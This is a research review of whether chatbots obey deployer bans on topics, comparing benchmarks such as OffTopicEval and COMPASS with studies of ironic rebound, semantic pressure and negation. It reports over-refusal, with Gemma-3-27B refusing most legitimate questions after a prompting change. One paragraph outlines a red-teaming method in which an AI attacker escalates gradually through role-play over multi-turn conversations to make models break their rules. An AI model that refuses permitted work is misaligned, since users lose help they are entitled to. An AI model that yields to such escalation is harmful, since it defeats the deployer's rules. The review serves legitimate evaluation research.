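How often a chatbot refuses off-topic questions depends heavily on the model. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave models 21 narrow roles in *OffTopicEval* and asked them unrelated exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused between 95% and 99.9% of these, but Llama-3.1-8B refused only 25%. When the researchers disguised the questions to look like part of the chatbot's job, GPT-5's refusals fell from 98% to 63% and Llama-3.1-8B's to under 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 still refused 99% and 95%.

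Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results in *COMPASS*, a test for which they wrote lists of permitted and forbidden behaviour for eight organisations, including a carmaker whose chatbot must not mention other manufacturers. Seven leading models of 2025 handled over 97% of plainly permitted requests correctly but only 13% to 40% of plainly forbidden ones, with GPT-5 scoring lowest on the latter. The scores on forbidden requests were low partly because the test requires an explicit refusal, so a chatbot that moved smoothly to a permitted subject, as DPF trains models to do, would fail. But many failures were real. Among the wrong answers to disguised requests, more than 60% of those from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 began with a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content. The untrained OpenHermes models had made a similar mistake in reverse order.

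Persistent attempts get models to break rules more often than a single request does. Varshney and colleagues also had an AI attacker plan conversations of up to seven turns that moved gradually from innocent questions to forbidden ones, often through role-play. With five strategies to try against each rule, the attacker got GPT-4o to break 25% of the rules and Qwen3-8B to break 84%. Human annotators agreed only moderately with the AI judge on a small sample of these conversations, so the exact rates are uncertain. Models can also break rules without an attacker. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obeyed 89% of the constraints in force at the first turn of a conversation and 65% of those in force at the eighth. DPF's test of one final reply would miss both kinds of failure.

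Combinations of rules, which Castricato and colleagues left to future work, are still hard for models to follow. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests that involve several company policies at once, such as a request for both product information that the chatbot may give and health advice that it may not. Five models made errors on 2% to 4% of requests when only one policy applied. When the same requirements had to be met together, error rates across nine models ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers selected these requests to expose failures, and models made far fewer errors on combinations generated without that selection method. Most of the requests also mix a permission with a restriction, so they do not show how a model would handle a list of several Pink Elephants.

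Better prompting can close some of the gap. Lei and colleagues added a line to each user message telling the model to focus on its system prompt, and Llama-3.3-70B's refusal rate on disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%. But the same line made Gemma-3-27B refuse most legitimate questions.

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models on seven of their organisations and tested them on the eighth, a telecoms company. Correct handling of disguised forbidden requests rose from 0% to between 60% and 62%, with little loss on permitted ones. This supports the idea behind DPF that a model can learn to follow rules it did not see in training, though about four in ten disguised requests still succeeded.

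## Tests of whether forbidding a topic makes a model mention it

Castricato and colleagues also claimed that bans fail because naming a topic in a model's prompt makes the model more likely to mention it, even when the instruction is to avoid it. The name "Pink Elephant" alludes to this claimed effect. If they are right, a model may mention a topic more often when the deployer bans it in the system prompt than when the deployer leaves it out.

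A model told not to mention a topic may ignore the ban and raise the topic about as often as it would have anyway, or the ban may make it raise the topic more often. Only the second result supports the claim that forbidding a topic makes a model mention it. A single mention isn't enough to tell which has happened, so a researcher has to compare how often the model mentions the topic with and without the ban.

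### The paper's evidence and the human analogy

In the paper's tests, only OpenHermes-7B without the paper's added training mentioned the forbidden subject more often under the ban. Its rate of mentions rose by 0.03 ± 0.013, while the other models' rates stayed level or fell. If the ± figure is a standard error, the rise is about 2.3 standard errors, which chance would not often produce, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because the dialogues draw on so few pairs of subjects. The paper gives no base rate for its other held-out dialogues, so readers can't check whether the rise recurs there.

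The scoring may also have contributed to the rise, because GPT-4 may have counted open refusals to discuss the topic as mentions of it. A chatbot has no reason to refuse when no topic is banned, and three extra refusals per hundred replies would account for the whole rise.

Later in the paper, Castricato and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the untrained OpenHermes models mentioned the Pink Elephant "marginally more frequently, and certainly not less frequently". This is good evidence that the models ignored the ban, but only weak evidence that the ban made them mention the topic more.

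The evidence for the human effect behind the name is also weaker than the comparison implies. In the standard experiment, psychologists ask people to report each thought of a white bear, tell some of them to suppress it for several minutes, and then let everyone think freely. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reviewed this research and found that people usually think of the bear less while they are trying not to. The exception seems to be when something else is taxing their attention. The well-known rebound comes after the ban ends, and in one meta-analysis it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for publication bias. A chatbot's ban lasts for the whole conversation, so the closer human parallel is the drop in thoughts during suppression, which goes against the paper's claim.

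### Semantic pressure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the effect of the simplest possible ban. Rana reran every experiment for the current version, which replaces a January 2026 version that contained several errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had to answer 2,500 prompts in one word. Each prompt had one obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word, and drew 16 answers per prompt, which gave 40,000 answers under the ban.

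Rana calls the pull towards the forbidden word semantic pressure, written P₀. It is the probability that the model's answer begins with that word when there is no ban. The measure adds up the word's different capitalisations but leaves out longer words, so "Paris" counts and "Parisian" does not. Rana then fitted a curve for the probability p that an answer breaks the ban:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

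σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. At a pressure of 0.1, the curve gives σ(−2.67), or about 6%, and at 0.9 it gives σ(−0.47), or about 39%. The table compares the curve's value at the middle of each range with what the model did.

| Pressure (P₀) | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
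| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The curve describes averages, and prompts with the same pressure varied widely around it.

Without the ban, the model would have given the word at least 80% of the time in that range, so a failure rate of 44% means the ban was working, but not well enough. To see where it backfired, Rana compared each word's probability with and without the ban. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's answer contained the word when the model always chose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and 624 prompts failed. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures and in 13% of the successes. In another 40% of failures, it had lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough, and in the remaining third it had changed the probability little. The ban therefore does sometimes backfire in this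 model, but weak suppression accounts for nearly three times as many failures.

Backfire was the typical failure when the pressure was low. This is nearly true by definition, because a model that was unlikely to use a word will hardly ever choose it unless the ban made it likelier. Such cases were also rare, at 62 of the 1,004 prompts in the lowest range. Rana's figures imply that the ban barely changed the word's average probability in that range, but cut it by about 0.56 in the highest range. A deployer therefore gains little by banning a topic that would seldom have come up, and runs a small risk of introducing it. Rana suggests banning a category or describing the word without naming it, but has not tested either.

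### Where the model decides

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts an internal state, and the model turns the final state into probabilities for the next word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered from 0, and Rana estimated what the model would answer if it stopped after each one.

With or without the ban, the forbidden word had almost no probability up to layer 21 and emerged only in the last six layers. On high-pressure prompts without the ban, its probability climbed to nearly the same level in the prompts where the model later obeyed the ban (0.93) and those where it later broke it (0.94). With the ban, the probability rose and then dropped to 0.22 in the successes but reached 0.86 in the failures, so whether the model obeyed depended on whether the last layers lowered the word's probability again.

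The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of such failures, but also in 93% of successes. This difference in attention therefore can't be what makes a ban fail, although it is a popular explanation.

### Rebound under distraction

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, reported a much stronger effect. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on 5,000 prompts made from templates. One example is an instruction to write about farm animals without mentioning sheep. Up to 1,024 tokens of filler follow the instruction. The filler is related text, grammatical text with little content, or repetition. They measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the word was much more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest filler. Related text generally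 produced the largest effect and repetition the smallest.

Mann and colleagues call this ironic rebound, but their comparison can't show that the ban caused it, because the baseline is the same ban followed by the longest filler, not a prompt without a ban. Language models tend to repeat words they have just seen, so "sheep" might be more likely soon after any sentence that contains it. They also defined a score that compares the ban with a matched prompt without one, but their rebound curves and summary table use the longest-filler baseline instead. Their abstract says rebound grows with longer distractors, but in all eight models that clearly showed rebound, it had halved within the first quarter of the range of filler lengths.

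The researchers also looked for the cause inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They disabled more than 1,000 of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier words to the current position, one at a time. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect. The heads that most increased the forbidden word's probability were in layers 12 to 17 of 32, and those that most reduced it were mostly in layers 8 to 13. The heads that increased it may be ordinary copying heads that would raise the probability of any recently seen word, and the paper reports no test of that.

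### Traces of a banned concept

A ban might also keep a word out of a reply while the idea still influences the reply. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested this with 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears. In a typical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B had to describe an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear. The model named the concept in 10% of replies when the prompt banned nothing, in 12% when the prompt banned something unrelated, and in none when the prompt banned the concept.

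The zero rate is probably due largely to the method. Ramnauth and Scassellati's analysis of the ban excluded replies that named the banned concept, and it included only 375 of 408 replies. If all 33 missing replies named the concept, the true rate was about 8%, not far below the base rate.

The remaining replies were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than replies written without a ban, by 0.012 on the study's similarity score. Telling the model to include the concept raised the score by 0.12. The small rise is also poor evidence of backfire because the replies were 0.0115 less similar to the concept than replies written under a ban on something unrelated. If naming white bears had drawn the model towards them, banning white bears should have produced replies closer to that concept than banning flowers did.

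Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each concept in the model's internal activity. The probes detected a concept much more strongly when the prompt banned it than when the prompt didn't mention it, but overall somewhat less strongly than when the prompt asked for it. The researchers accept that this is not the white bear effect in its strong form. A model has to represent a concept to avoid it, so we should expect some trace even when a ban works perfectly.

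### Why the three studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about whether bans increase mentions comes from the studies' different comparisons. Rana's study and Ramnauth and Scassellati's study both measured mentions without a ban, and neither found that bans generally increase them. Only Mann and colleagues report a general rebound, and their main measure has no such baseline.

The tasks also differ in how hard they make it to obey a ban. Avoiding a forbidden word is much harder when it is the one obvious answer to a question than when the task is to describe the Arctic without mentioning bears. Mann and colleagues measured the probability of one next word instead of having the models write replies, and several of their models, such as GPT-2 Small, had not been trained to follow instructions.

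The studies also place the decisive step in different parts of the network, Rana in the last layers and Mann and colleagues in the middle. Both could be right, because they measured different things. Rana tracked when the forbidden word becomes the likely answer, while Mann and colleagues looked for heads that influence that answer. Heads in the middle may gather information that later layers use to choose a word. Ramnauth and Scassellati also found a few middle-layer heads that attended more to a concept when it was banned than when the model was told to include it, although average attention to the concept was lower under the ban. But the studies used different models, and nobody has yet tested this explanation by running both kinds of analysis on the same one.

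### Negation without a named word

More recent models still have trouble with a related task. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" It measured how often models gave the same answer to the negated question after answering the ordinary one correctly. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 37% for Gemma 3-27B to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B. It was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

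These figures don't mean that the models would break half of all bans. Unlike a ban, the negated question never names the answer to avoid (Madrid), so the model has to work it out and then reject it. People also rarely ask such questions seriously, and a model may take the "not" for a mistake. But the task is useful for the backfire debate because the models failed even though the prompt contained no forbidden word that could prime them. On average, they failed more often when they were more confident of the original answer, much as Qwen did under high semantic pressure.

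Yoon and colleagues traced the failures to a suppression mechanism that was active but too weak. In Gemma 3-12B, one attention head normally helps retrieve the original answer by attending to words such as "Spain". Under negation, its attention to those words fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original answer.

Their remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), exaggerates the change that negation already makes. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. For each pair of questions, a frozen copy of the model supplies the scores for the first word of the answer, and the researchers compute a target:

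target = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

This β is a multiplier of at least 1, unrelated to the β in DPO. The researchers raise it until some other word outscores the original answer by as much as that answer led its closest rival on the plain question. In an invented example, Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 on the plain question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one, so Madrid still scores higher under negation. A multiplier of about 2.7 brings Madrid down to 4.7 and Paris up to 8.7, so Paris now leads by 4. A more confident original answer receives a larger correction because its lead is larger. The researchers then train the model to match the target scores, with a penalty for changing its behaviour on plain questions.

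Training Gemma 3-12B on one set of questions raised the rate at which it changed its answer from 58% to 97% on held-out questions from that set, and from 47% to 85% on five other sets. Its general ability barely changed.

### Implications for DPF

The evidence points more towards bans failing because suppression is too weak than because naming the topic backfires. Training can strengthen weak suppression, whereas the obvious remedy for backfire would be to stop naming the topic. DPF's results fit the weak-suppression explanation, since the training cut mentions under a ban and left the base rates almost unchanged. DPF could therefore be useful even if the paper is mostly wrong about backfire.

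Yoon and colleagues also tried DPO, the objective that DPF uses. The preferred reply was an answer to another question of the same type, and the rejected reply was the model's original answer. The trained model changed its answer at least 99% of the time, but at most about half of the new answers were the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asked for one. DPF may prevent this problem because its preferred reply is a revision that fits the conversation and its higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. However, the DPF paper's main test would not detect the problem if it occurred.

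None of these studies examined a DPF-trained model. A direct test would measure semantic pressure and the effect of a ban in OpenHermes before and after DPF. If DPF strengthens suppression, it should make the forbidden word much less likely when there is a ban, including on the high-pressure prompts where bans now fail most often, without changing the word's likelihood when there is no ban.
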